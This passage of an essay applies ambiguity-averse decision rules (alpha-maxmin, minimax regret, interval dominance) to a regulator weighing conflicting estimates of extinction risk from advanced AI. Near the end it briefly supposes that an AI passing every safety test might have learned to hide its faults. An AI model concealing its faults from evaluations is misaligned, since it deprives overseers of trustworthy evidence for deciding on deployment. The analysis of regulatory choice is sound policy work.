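In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between looking only at the worst case and looking only at the best. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, later gave axioms for a version that applies to a set of probabilities. Each option's score is

alpha × (worst expected payoff) + (1 − alpha) × (best expected payoff).

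When alpha is 1, this is maxmin. When alpha is 0, only the best expected payoff counts. (Some papers put alpha on the best payoff instead, so a high alpha there means boldness.)

For proceeding, the worst expected loss is 3 units and the best is 0.38, so the score is a loss of 0.38 + 2.62 × alpha. Holding always loses *C*. The cut-off is therefore

*T* = 0.38% + 2.62% × alpha.

| Alpha | Cut-off | Decision at a 1% limit |
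|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | Proceed |
| 0.2 | 0.90% | Proceed |
| 0.5 | 1.69% | Hold |
| 0.8 | 2.48% | Hold |
| 1 | 3% | Hold |

With a limit of 1%, the regulator proceeds only if alpha is below 0.237. HSE's limit for the public, converted to the period up to 2100, is 0.78%, and with that limit alpha must be below about 0.15.

Ellsberg's urn shows how bold those values are. The chance of black is between zero and two thirds, so a bet on black scores (1 − alpha) × 2/3, while a bet on red scores 1/3. The player prefers red only if alpha is above a half, and the same condition applies to preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". One value of alpha can therefore explain both of the usual choices, but no single probability of black can. A regulator with an alpha below 0.237 would prefer the unknown odds, as a minority of people do.

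Someone who made the usual choices at the urn and kept the same alpha for AI would have a cut-off above 1.69% and would hold. People might reasonably use a different alpha for extinction than for a $100 prize, but it would be odd to be bolder about extinction.

### The same sums as a weighted average

The threshold of 0.237 for alpha is also the weight on the experts at which the weighted average of the two estimates reaches 1%. This is no coincidence. Write an option's expected loss at probability *p* as *a* + *bp*. For proceeding, *a* is 0 and *b* is 100. For holding, *a* is *C* and *b* is 0. Since *b* is never negative, each option's loss is greatest at the experts' estimate, *p*<sub>E</sub>, and smallest at the superforecasters', *p*<sub>S</sub>. (Holding loses the same at both.) The alpha-maxmin score is then

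alpha × (*a* + *bp*<sub>E</sub>) + (1 − alpha) × (*a* + *bp*<sub>S</sub>) = *a* + *b* × [alpha × *p*<sub>E</sub> + (1 − alpha) × *p*<sub>S</sub>].

The expression in square brackets is the linear pool with a weight of alpha on the experts. In the base case, a regulator with an alpha of 0.3 therefore makes the same choice at every limit as one who maximizes expected utility with a weight of 0.3 on the experts.

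The weight expresses how likely the regulator thinks the experts' estimate is to be the right one to use, so it should rise if the experts' forecasts do well. Alpha, by contrast, expresses an attitude to not knowing, and no forecasting result can show that it should be 0.3 rather than 0.6. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that theories of this kind make the response to ambiguity a matter of taste. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who pointed out that people can sensibly ask for expert advice on probabilities but not on what their tastes should be. The objection is particularly awkward for a regulator, who has to justify decisions to people with other tastes.

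The two methods also respond differently to new estimates. Suppose ten more groups of forecasters, each as credible as the first two, all put the risk at 0.5%. The equally weighted average of the twelve estimates would be 0.70%, and a regulator who used it would proceed. With an alpha of 0.5, the cut-off would stay at 1.69% because the new estimates lie inside the original range, so the regulator would still hold.

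With other options, the choices can differ even when the estimates stay the same. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. These are three of the six options:

| Option | If heads | If tails | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Payment either way, more on heads | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Fixed payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

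Maxmin favours the fixed payment because it has the best worst case of the six options, but it never has the highest expected payoff, whatever the probability of heads. The bet on tails is better below 40%, and the second option is better above 40%. At exactly 40%, both are worth 2.40. A person who followed expected utility would therefore never choose the fixed payment, whatever weights they gave the two ends of the range.

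The proof for the base case fails here because the worst probability depends on the option. A person who follows maxmin judges the bet on tails as if heads had a 70% chance, and the second option as if heads had a 28% chance. The regulator doesn't face this problem when choosing between proceeding and holding, because neither option does better when extinction is more likely.

### Decisions in stages

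Al-Najjar and Weinstein think aversion to ambiguity looks reasonable only while people make one choice at a time. They consider a choice rational if the person would stand by it after seeing an analysis of what it involves, a test they take from Gilboa and Schmeidler's own later work.

In one of their examples, adapted here to the urn with 30 red balls, a player has two options. The first is a free bet on "red or yellow". The second costs $1 and pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the player is told so and then chooses between betting on red and betting on black. The player takes the second option and plans to bet on black, because that plan amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds.

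The organiser then announces that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now between one third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. A player who applies maxmin to these new ranges switches to red. The player has therefore paid $1 for the bet on "red or yellow" after turning it down when it was free, and is $1 worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

A player who expected this would prefer not to hear the announcement, and might even pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who chose not to look at available data should feel embarrassed.

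Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Information is useful, but at the urn it also leads the player to abandon a good plan, so a sensible person might refuse the information to keep to the plan. That explains the player's choice, but it would not reassure people whose regulator refused to read new evidence about AI.

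Other theorists have tried to prevent the switch. One approach limits maxmin to information that can't cause a reversal, such as being told whether the ball is red. Another has the player discard the probabilities that would make them change their plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the first approach leaves people without advice in ordinary situations, and that the second lets them choose their beliefs to suit their plans.

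The regulator's decision avoids most of this trouble. The player switches because which probability is worst depends on the bet. If the experts' estimates give the worst result for every plan the regulator could make, the regulator behaves exactly like someone who believes the experts and updates on the evidence in the usual way, and such a person never pays for something they could have had for free. The difficulty returns if holding also has uncertain dangers, such as the pandemic above, because the worst estimate for each option may then come from a different group.

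Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people dislike unknown odds out of a habit learned in everyday life. Someone offering a bet or selling a used car often knows more than the other party and may have arranged the odds in their own favour. Suspicion is useful there, but people carry it over to laboratory urns, where nobody is trying to cheat them. On this account, maxmin is sensible when an opponent may have set the odds but a mistake when a ball is drawn at random.

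An AI developer who wants permission to proceed probably knows more about its systems than the regulator and gains from approval, so it is closer to the used-car dealer than to the urn. That would be a good reason to distrust low estimates from developers, but it is a much weaker reason to disregard the superforecasters, who were not seeking approval.

### Separating alpha from the range

Under alpha-maxmin, a person's decisions also may not show whether they are cautious or merely think the danger could be large. A regulator with a cut-off of 1.69% might have an alpha of 0.5 and a range from 0.38% to 3%. The same cut-off would result from an alpha of 1 and a range that stopped at 1.69%, or from an alpha of 0.25 and a range that went up to 5.62%.

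Ghirardato and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at a person's preferences over many options. They pick out the preferences that ambiguity does not affect, roughly those that stay the same when both options are mixed with any third. These preferences determine a set of probabilities, and the person's other choices then show their attitude to ambiguity. But Nehring (2016) argues that we cannot formally infer what lies behind behaviour from behaviour alone. The set might describe a person's choices perfectly without representing what the person believes.

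The regulator can publish its range before it settles on alpha, which puts it in a better position than a theorist who can observe only someone's choices. But a regulator that wanted to proceed at a 1% limit could still do so in two ways. It could set alpha at 0.2, or it could keep alpha at 0.5 and find grounds for lowering the top of the range to 1.5%, which would bring the cut-off down to 0.94%. Critics could use evidence about the experts to challenge the lower range, but not the lower alpha.

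## Minimax regret: avoid the largest mistake

A regulator who finds maxmin too cautious but doesn't want to choose an alpha can use minimax regret. This rule picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest, so it counts both needless delay and avoidable catastrophe as mistakes.

With a limit of 1%, the regulator still holds. The cut-off is 1.69% if "the best available choice" means the best choice for someone who knew the true probability of extinction, and about 2.92% if it means the best choice for someone who knew whether extinction would happen.

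### Needless caution as a mistake

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) traces this way of measuring regret to a 1951 paper by Savage. Three years later, in the first edition of his book, Savage used it to explain Wald's theory, which was for statisticians who thought it meaningless to assign probabilities to hypotheses. Wald had used "loss" to mean negative income, but Savage used it to mean the difference between what a person gets and what they could have got by knowing which hypothesis was true. He considered this the only defensible meaning in that setting.

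The change matters because some losses are unavoidable. If the experts are right, the regulator's best option is to hold, and that still loses 1 unit. A regulator who uses maxmin counts all 3 units of expected loss against proceeding, while one who uses regret counts only the 2 units that holding would have saved.

"Regret" here means only how much better another choice would have been. Savage disliked the word because it sounds emotional and suggests that people find out how much better they could have done. The regulator probably never would. If it held the work back, nobody would learn whether the work would have been safe, and if it let the work proceed and extinction followed, nobody would be left to feel regret.

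Savage later withdrew his support. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statisticians who define probability by long-run frequency. He had hoped to justify those methods in terms of personal probabilities, but admitted that he had failed.

The economist Charles Manski still defends the rule. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he criticises the convention medical researchers use to decide whether a new treatment is better than the old one. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. He sees no reason why a doctor should tolerate one mistake so much more than the other, or ignore how much harm each would do. Minimax regret treats the two mistakes alike and takes account of their size. A regulator who puts the whole burden of proof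 on AI developers, as Russell would, is closer to the medical convention.

Manski also argues in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) that if an option's largest regret is small, the option is close to the best one whatever the truth turns out to be. Maxmin doesn't guarantee this, because the option with the best worst case may be far from the best in every other case.

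*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) gives an example of this, in which a newspaper seller buys copies at 0.1 each, sells them at 2, and has to order before knowing the demand. Each unsold copy loses 0.1, and each missed sale forgoes 1.9. For a sample in which demand averages about 100 copies, the best order is about 117. A seller who prepares for the worst pattern of demand within a certain distance of the sample orders about 112. The larger order did better for most of the bell-shaped patterns of demand within that distance, and its advantage when it did better was much larger than its shortfall when it did worse.

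The regulator can't expect to come that close to the best choice. At a limit of 1%, even the option with the smaller maximum regret could turn out 0.62 units worse than the best choice, more than half the cost of holding.

Climate policy is a closer precedent than newspapers, because several models give different forecasts and nobody can show which is best. Manski describes work with Sanstad and DeCanio that treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The regulator also has conflicting forecasts and a costly precaution, although climate models at least share the same basic physics.

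### Regret if the true probability were known

Fiechtner and Blanchet call the first version of the rule ex-ante regret. It compares an option's expected loss with the lowest expected loss that someone who knew the true probability could achieve.

If the experts are right, proceeding has an expected loss of 3 units and holding loses *C*. For any limit below 3%, holding is the better choice, so the regret from proceeding is 3 − *C*. If the superforecasters are right, proceeding has an expected loss of only 0.38 units. For any limit above 0.38%, proceeding is then better, and the regret from holding is *C* − 0.38. Probabilities between the two estimates produce smaller regrets. In terms of the limit, the largest regrets are

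proceeding: (3% − *T*) × *L*

holding: (*T* − 0.38%) × *L*.

They are equal when *T* is halfway between the two estimates, at 1.69%, which is therefore the cut-off.

| Limit | Largest regret from proceeding | Largest regret from holding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.12 | Hold |
| 1% | 2 | 0.62 | Hold |
| 1.69% | 1.31 | 1.31 | Either |
| 2% | 1 | 1.62 | Proceed |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 2.12 | Proceed |

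This is also the cut-off for an equally weighted average of the estimates, and for alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 0.5. Manski proves a similar result in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024). When a planner knows the value of the current policy but has only a range for the value of a new one, minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximizing expected utility with the new policy valued at the midpoint of its range. In the same setting, maximin keeps the current policy whatever the data show.

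The regulator can therefore behave as if the two groups were equally credible without believing it. If another thousand forecasters agreed with the superforecasters, the cut-off would not change. Savage described a version of the rule for a group whose members agree about what they want but not about the probabilities. He called it undemocratic because it makes no difference how many members hold each opinion.

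Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, define an option's regret as the most a person could expect to gain by swapping it for another. They prove that someone who minimises regret never picks an option that another option beats under every probability in the range.

More uncertainty can also make the regulator bolder, which is a less welcome feature of this rule. Suppose the limit is 1.6%. With the original range, the largest regret is 1.4 units from proceeding and 1.22 from holding, so the regulator holds. If a credible new group then puts the risk at 0.1%, the largest regret from holding rises to 1.5 and the regulator proceeds. Under maxmin, adding a low estimate could never have that effect.

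Fiechtner and Blanchet report that this behaviour led other researchers to look for a different rule, but they don't consider it a fault. They think the response to a wider range should depend on how much there is to gain and lose at each end. The newspaper seller, for instance, has good reason to order more when demand is less certain, because missed sales cost much more than unsold copies. The argument also applies to the regulator if the new estimate is credible, since it is evidence that holding might waste more than anyone had thought. It is less convincing if the new group is careless, because ex-ante regret gives a careless estimate as much influence as a credible one.

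### Regret if the outcome were known

The second version, ex-post regret, compares each option with the best choice for someone who knew what would happen. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) sets out the rule. For each option, the regulator finds the regret for each outcome, averages those regrets using each probability in the range, and takes the highest average.

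| Option | Regret if the AI would cause extinction | Regret if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 − *C* | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | *C* |

At probability *p*, the expected regret is *p* × (100 − *C*) from proceeding and (1 − *p*) × *C* from holding. The worst estimate for proceeding is the experts' 3%, and the worst for holding is the superforecasters' 0.38%. The regulator is indifferent when

0.03 × (100 − *C*) = 0.9962 × *C*.

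Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the cut-off:

*T* = 3% / (1 + 3% − 0.38%), or about 2.92%.

That is only slightly below maxmin's cut-off of 3%. At a limit of 1%, the largest expected regrets are 2.97 units from proceeding and about 1 from holding, so the regulator holds under either version. At 2%, the regrets are 2.94 and 1.99, so the regulator holds under this version but proceeds under the other.

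The versions disagree because knowing the outcome is much more useful than knowing the probability. At a limit of 2%, someone who knew that the risk was 3% would hold and lose 2 units. Someone who knew the outcome would hold only if the AI was going to cause extinction. The chance of that is 3%, so their expected loss would be 3% of 2 units, or 0.06 units.

| At a limit of 2% | If the experts are right | If the superforecasters are right |
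|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from proceeding | 3 | 0.38 |
| Loss from holding | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest expected loss, knowing the probability | 2 | 0.38 |
| Lowest expected loss, knowing the outcome | 0.06 | 0.0076 |

Regret is an option's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss possible. If the experts are right, a regulator using ex-ante regret subtracts 2 units from the loss of proceeding, which leaves a regret of 1. A regulator using ex-post regret subtracts almost nothing from any of the losses, and so compares nearly the same figures as under maxmin.

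This happens only because both estimates are low. If they were 30% and 60%, the cut-off would be 45% with ex-ante regret, about 46% with ex-post regret and 60% with maxmin.

Fiechtner and Blanchet choose ex-ante regret because it measures the loss from not knowing the true probability, while *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) uses ex-post regret. Ex-ante regret seems fairer to the regulator, because ex-post regret counts fire insurance as a mistake for everyone whose house doesn't burn down. Similarly, even if the risk really is 3% and holding is the right decision at a 1% limit, holding still has an expected ex-post regret of 0.97 units, because the work would probably have been harmless.

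The best argument for ex-post regret is that an event that can happen only once may have no true probability. Either AI will cause extinction or it won't, and the 0.38% and 3% estimates may be only opinions about which will happen. Someone who accepts this can still use ex-ante regret, but has to interpret it differently. With a 1% limit, the 2 units of regret from proceeding would measure how bad that decision looks to the experts, and the 0.62 units from holding would measure how bad that decision looks to the superforecasters.

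Halpern and Leung also propose multiplying each regret by a weight that reflects how credible the underlying probability is. The most credible probability gets a weight of 1, and each of the others gets a weight between 0 and 1. The weights change with the evidence. In their example, a delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes, and either one or ten of them broke. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact. The chance of that is 90% if one broke and about 35% if ten did, so the weight on ten breakages falls from 1 to about 0.39.

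The tournament's AI benchmark results favoured the experts by about 2.5 to one, so the weight on the superforecasters' estimate would also fall to about 0.39. Applying the weights to ex-ante regret raises the cut-off from 1.69% to about 2.26%. The earlier doubts about using these results to judge extinction forecasts apply here too.

### Splitting the decision

So far the regulator has had to choose one option outright. Manski also considers planners who can give one treatment to some people and a different treatment to the rest. Suppose that the regulator could proceed to the extent of a fraction *z*, with the risk and the benefits both in proportion. The regret would be *z* × (3 − *C*) if the experts are right and (1 − *z*) × (*C* − 0.38) if the superforecasters are. A larger *z* raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the regulator does best by making them equal:

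*z* = (*T* − 0.38%) / 2.62%.

At a limit of 1%, the regulator would give proceeding a 24% share and holding the rest. The largest regret would then be 0.47 units, compared with 0.62 from holding outright. Manski shows in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) that someone who faces ambiguity about which of two options is better can always reduce their largest regret by mixing them. He explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that if the law or a principle of equal treatment rules out a mixture, the planner should choose the option that would have had the larger share. At a 1% limit, the regulator would therefore hold.

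A mixture makes sense for many medical treatments. If a hospital gives 24% of its patients a new drug, a bad drug harms only those patients. As Manski states, this requires that one person's treatment not affect anyone else's results. Extinction risk doesn't meet that condition, because if the regulator allowed the work only in countries with 24% of the world's population, the other 76% would be in just as much danger.

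Allowing 24% of the projects would help only if the risk fell in proportion. If those projects were enough to create all of the danger but produced only 24% of the benefits, the compromise would be worse than allowing every project, whichever group was right. Its expected loss would be 3.76 units on the experts' estimate and 1.14 on the superforecasters', compared with 3 and 0.38 for allowing every project.

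The regulator could avoid this problem by using a lottery with a 24% chance of proceeding, which would make the sums above exactly right. Savage illustrates the idea with a reader who can't decide between two detective stories at a rental library and tosses a coin. He notes that nobody who follows expected utility could strictly prefer the coin toss to both books, because its expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed both.

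Deciding humanity's future by lottery would be hard to defend, and the result would be hard to stick to. If the draw came out "proceed", the largest regret would be back at 2 units, and a regulator who applied the rule again would want another draw.

### When a new option changes the order of the others

The most common objection to minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose the limit is 2% and the regulator uses ex-ante regret. When there are only two options, the regulator proceeds. Engineers then develop a safeguard that costs 0.5 units and removes 90% of the risk.

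| Option | Expected loss if the superforecasters are right | Expected loss if the experts are right | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.38 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Hold | 2 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Safeguard | 0.54 | 0.8 | | 0.16 |

If the experts are right, the best choice is now the safeguard, with an expected loss of 0.8 units, so proceeding without it has a regret of 2.2 units. The largest regret from holding doesn't change, because it arises if the superforecasters are right, when the best choice is still to proceed without the safeguard. The regulator used to prefer proceeding to holding and now prefers holding, although neither option has changed. This reversal can't happen under expected utility, maxmin or alpha-maxmin, because an option's score under those rules doesn't depend on the alternatives.

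The reversal has no practical effect here, since the regulator would choose the safeguard. Halpern and Leung show that adding an option can also change the choice, even if the new option isn't chosen. In their example, a robot can continue its delivery, go back for new cupcakes, or stop to check the damage. Continuing gains 10,000 if one cupcake broke and loses 10,000 if ten did. Going back gains nothing, and checking gains 5,001 or loses 4,999. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, at 4,999. Now suppose the robot gets a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of continuing. The maximum regret from checking rises to 14,999, but continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot should continue.

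Something similar could happen to the regulator. With a limit of 1.6%, it would hold. A developer then proposes racing ahead, which would bring extra benefits worth 1 unit but triple the risk. The expected loss from racing would be 0.14 units if the superforecasters are right and 8 if the experts are. The regulator rejects racing because its largest regret, 6.4 units, is by far the highest of the three options. But racing would have been the best choice if the superforecasters were right, so the largest regret from holding rises from 1.22 to 1.46 units. The largest regret from proceeding is still 1.4 units, so the regulator now allows the ordinary work because the developer proposed a reckless alternative.

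Defenders can reply that the alternatives affect how serious a mistake is. Going without protection is worse when protection is cheap than when none is available. The British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable follows the same principle. Not every new option can change the ranking, either, because one of Halpern and Leung's axioms is that adding an option leaves the order of the others unchanged if the new one would never be strictly the best choice.

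Manski's approach suggests a further reply. He treats the set of options as fixed before the analysis begins. He uses decision theory to advise people on the choice they actually face, and is less interested in axioms about how they would choose in hypothetical cases. On this view, it doesn't matter that the regulator would have ranked the options differently without the safeguard.

These replies work well for the safeguard but less well for racing, which is a terrible idea even though it would be the best choice under one estimate. They also assume that the list of options is already settled. A real regulator receives proposals from people who want a particular answer, and it would have to decide which proposals to take seriously before calculating any regrets.

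With a limit of 1%, the developer's trick would be much harder. The regulator would proceed with the ordinary work only if racing brought extra benefits worth more than 2.14 units, which is over twice the value of everything people would lose by going without advanced AI.

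## Interval dominance: decide only when the estimates allow it

Each of the rules so far leads to a decision at a limit of 1%, even though the two groups disagree about whether the work is within that limit. Interval dominance may not, because a regulator who uses it rejects an option only if its best expected payoff is below another option's worst. In the base case, the regulator holds if the limit is below 0.38% and proceeds if it is above 3%. Between those figures, the regulator can reject neither option and needs another way to choose.

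### Why a rule might give no answer

Kyburg (1988), in *In Defence of Intervals*, argues that people can have good reasons to reject some options without having a reason to pick any particular one of the rest. Suppose you know only that a ball has a 60% to 70% chance of being red, and a ticket pays $1 if it is. You would be irrational to pay more than 70 cents for the ticket or to sell one for less than 60 cents. Kyburg sees no grounds for criticising whatever you do at prices in between. Someone who valued the ticket at exactly 65 cents would be claiming to know more about the ball than you do.

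Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, said that declining to name a probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support any one number (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). He also thought that a set of probabilities represents a divided committee better than an average does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example of how averaging can go wrong. One person gives each of two events a one in three chance, and another gives each of them two in three. Both people think the events are independent. The equally weighted average gives each event a chance of one half, but it gives both happening a chance of 5/18, not the 1/4 it would be if they were independent. The average therefore implies a link between the events that neither person believes in.

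A follower of expected utility can explain the link. If the first event happens, that is evidence for the person who thought it likely, and that person also thinks the second event is likely. The link makes sense for an outsider deciding which person to believe, but it poorly describes what the two people themselves think. A regulator who reported the average as the state of expert opinion would mislead the public.

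Kyburg might have objected to the regulator using the tournament's range, because he wanted intervals to come from statistical knowledge, not subjective opinion. Nobody has statistics on extinctions caused by AI, so a strict follower of his might end up with a range from 0% to 100%, which would leave the regulator undecided at every limit. Levi's view suits the regulator better, since the range from 0.38% to 3% represents a disagreement between two groups.

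### Three verdicts on a limit

Proceeding has an expected loss of between 0.38 and 3 units, and holding loses *C*. The regulator rejects proceeding if even its smallest expected loss, 0.38 units, is greater than *C*. It rejects holding if *C* is greater than 3 units, the largest expected loss from proceeding. Since *T* is *C*/*L*, there are three possible verdicts:

- If *T* is below 0.38%, the work breaches the limit on both estimates, and the regulator holds.
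- If *T* is above 3%, the work meets the limit on both estimates, and the regulator proceeds.
- If *T* is between 0.38% and 3%, the verdict is "undecided".

Some of the limits from earlier sections give clear verdicts.

| Limit | Risk by 2100 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposed limit for extinction | 0.000078% | Breached |
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 0.78% | Undecided |
| The regulator's limit | 1% | Undecided |
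| Jones's break-even risk for faster growth, risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | Undecided |
| Jones's break-even risk for faster growth, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | Met |

So a regulator who adopted Russell's limit could stop the work without taking sides between the superforecasters and the experts.

Troffaes points out that narrowing the range can only reduce the number of options that remain. A new estimate can therefore turn "met" into "undecided" but never into "breached", because the old estimates are still below the limit. With a limit of 5%, the verdict is "met". If the regulator then admitted the concerned group's 20% estimate from the follow-up project, the verdict would become "undecided", whereas under maxmin the same estimate would change the decision from proceeding to holding.

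Critics complain that an interval replaces one falsely exact number with two. Kyburg replies that a fuzzier boundary would take even more numbers to describe. That is true, but the regulator should still be wary of verdicts when the limit is near either end of the range. At a limit of 2.5%, the verdict is "undecided" using the tournament medians, but it would be "met" using the median of 2% among experts who completed the follow-up survey.

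### Two stricter tests

Troffaes compares interval dominance with two stricter tests. He refers readers to a 2003 paper by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini for a discussion of interval dominance. That paper is about diagnosing dementia from incomplete data, where a doctor may find two possible diagnoses more useful than a single wrong one.

The first is maximality, which Peter Walley set out in an influential 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. It rules out an option if another has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range. The second is Levi's E-admissibility (E for "expectation"), which allows an option only if it has the highest expected payoff at one or more probabilities in the range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues report in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Savage had already defended a forerunner of E-admissibility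 for groups that have to decide together.

Troffaes's coin, which lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, shows how the tests differ. These are all six options he considers.

| Option | If heads | If tails | Expected payoff | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
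| Payment either way, more on heads | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Fixed payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| Bet on heads with a penalty | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| Payment either way, more on tails | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The tests are nested. Every option that passes E-admissibility also passes maximality, and every option that passes maximality also survives interval dominance.

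Interval dominance does not rule out the bet with a penalty, even though the plain bet on heads is worth more at every probability in the range. The rule compares the best payoff of one option with the worst payoff of another, even if those occur at different probabilities. Here, the penalty bet does best when heads is likely, and the plain bet does worst when heads is unlikely. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, conclude that interval dominance does not capture true dominance.

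The fixed payment passes maximality because no single alternative beats it throughout the range. But it is never the best option, and Troffaes shows that a lottery can beat it. A lottery with a 20% chance of the bet on tails and an 80% chance of the option that pays more on heads has an expected payoff of 2.40, whatever the probability of heads.

The two stricter tests, maximality and E-admissibility, have firmer foundations than interval dominance. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives a separate set of conditions that uniquely characterises each one. The main advantage of interval dominance is that it takes less work. With six options, it requires 12 calculations and maximality requires 30, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter.

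For the regulator's two options, all three tests give the same results, because the loss from holding is *C* at every probability. The results could differ if holding left some of the risk in place, since the losses from both options would then increase with the probability. In that case, the regulator would do better to use maximality.

### Who decides when the verdict is "undecided"

Kikuti and colleagues call rules such as interval dominance "indecision-prone", and some philosophers regard this as a serious fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jon Williamson's argument that such rules lead to paralysis, and replies that the purpose of the theory was to represent options as incomparable. This fairly defends the theory as an account of what people know, but it does not help a regulator who has to answer an application.

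For any limit between 0.38% and 3%, the regulator could not decide under this rule, so the outcome would depend on the existing law, which may have been written without AI in mind. The work would stop if companies need permission before they start, but continue if they may carry on until the regulator shows that they have breached the limit. The same limit and estimates would therefore lead to opposite results in two countries with different laws.

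The default also gives the side it favors a reason to prolong the disagreement. If work continues by default, a developer with a 1% limit needs only one credible group of forecasters below 1% to prevent a ban, while opponents need only one above 1% to keep work stopped if that is the default.

Leaving a series of choices undecided can also lead to a bad result. In an example that philosophers associate with Adam Elga, someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted is offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The expected payoff of each bet could be anything from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so the person may refuse the first and then, for the same reason, the second. Accepting both would have guaranteed a profit of $5.

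A person who knew about both offers in advance could avoid this by comparing complete plans, since a guaranteed $5 is better than nothing under any of the three tests. Similarly, the regulator would be wise to review a whole programme of work instead of ruling on each stage separately. But planning ahead does not make interval dominance fully consistent. Kikuti and colleagues show that a person who applies it stage by stage may reject an action from a plan they would have kept at the start. Maximality and E-admissibility do not have this problem.

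### A second rule

The regulator could use another rule to choose between the surviving options. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) note in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance* that the option maxmin favours always survives interval dominance. A regulator who applied interval dominance and then maxmin would therefore always make the same choice as one who used maxmin alone.

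Levi's own theory also has several steps, but they can change the result. According to Schervish and colleagues, he starts with E-admissibility and then considers other criteria, such as what he calls security. If someone facing Troffaes's six options applied E-admissibility and then chose the remaining option with the best worst case, they would take the payment that is higher on heads, which is worth at least 2.28. E-admissibility would already have ruled out the fixed payment, which maxmin favours.

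With only two options, the second rule alone determines the choice whenever the verdict is "undecided". At a limit of 1%, the regulator would hold if the second rule were maxmin or minimax regret, and proceed if it were alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 0.2. The first step is still worth publishing, because it shows the public that the estimates allowed either choice and that the regulator's attitude to uncertainty determined which one it made.

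### Waiting for evidence

Kyburg thought that when two bodies of evidence conflict and the difference matters, the right response is to look for more evidence. Weirich observes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that an imprecise probability may stay imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives.

At a limit of 1%, the verdict could change without overwhelming evidence, provided both groups saw it. Evidence that was just over three times as likely if AI was safe as if it was going to cause extinction would bring the experts' estimate down to 1% and make the verdict "met". Evidence that was about 2.65 times as likely if AI was going to cause extinction as if it was safe would bring the superforecasters' estimate up to 1%, and anything stronger would make the verdict "breached".

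These figures are based on the assumption that both groups interpret the evidence in the same way, which they may not. If an advanced AI passed every safety test, one group might be reassured while the other might suspect that the AI had learned to hide its faults. If the superforecasters' estimate then fell to 0.2% and the experts' rose to 5%, the regulator would be undecided over a wider range of limits than before.

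Philosophers call this widening dilation, and it can happen even when a person knows in advance that it will. In an example from Roger White, a friend knows whether a claim is true and you have no idea. He paints over a fair coin to hide which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The chance of heads is now the chance that the claim is true, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The range would have widened just as much if the denial had landed face up.

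If the regulator included the tournament's seven estimates of zero, the lower end of the range would stay at zero however the other estimates changed, so the verdict could never be "breached".

Waiting also leaves the problem of the default unsolved.

### A burden of proof on the developer

The regulator could instead choose the default openly, by requiring the developer to show that the work meets the limit. This gives the job of finding evidence to the party best placed to do it. If the regulator had to prove a breach, a developer would have little reason to investigate dangers that might lead to a ban.

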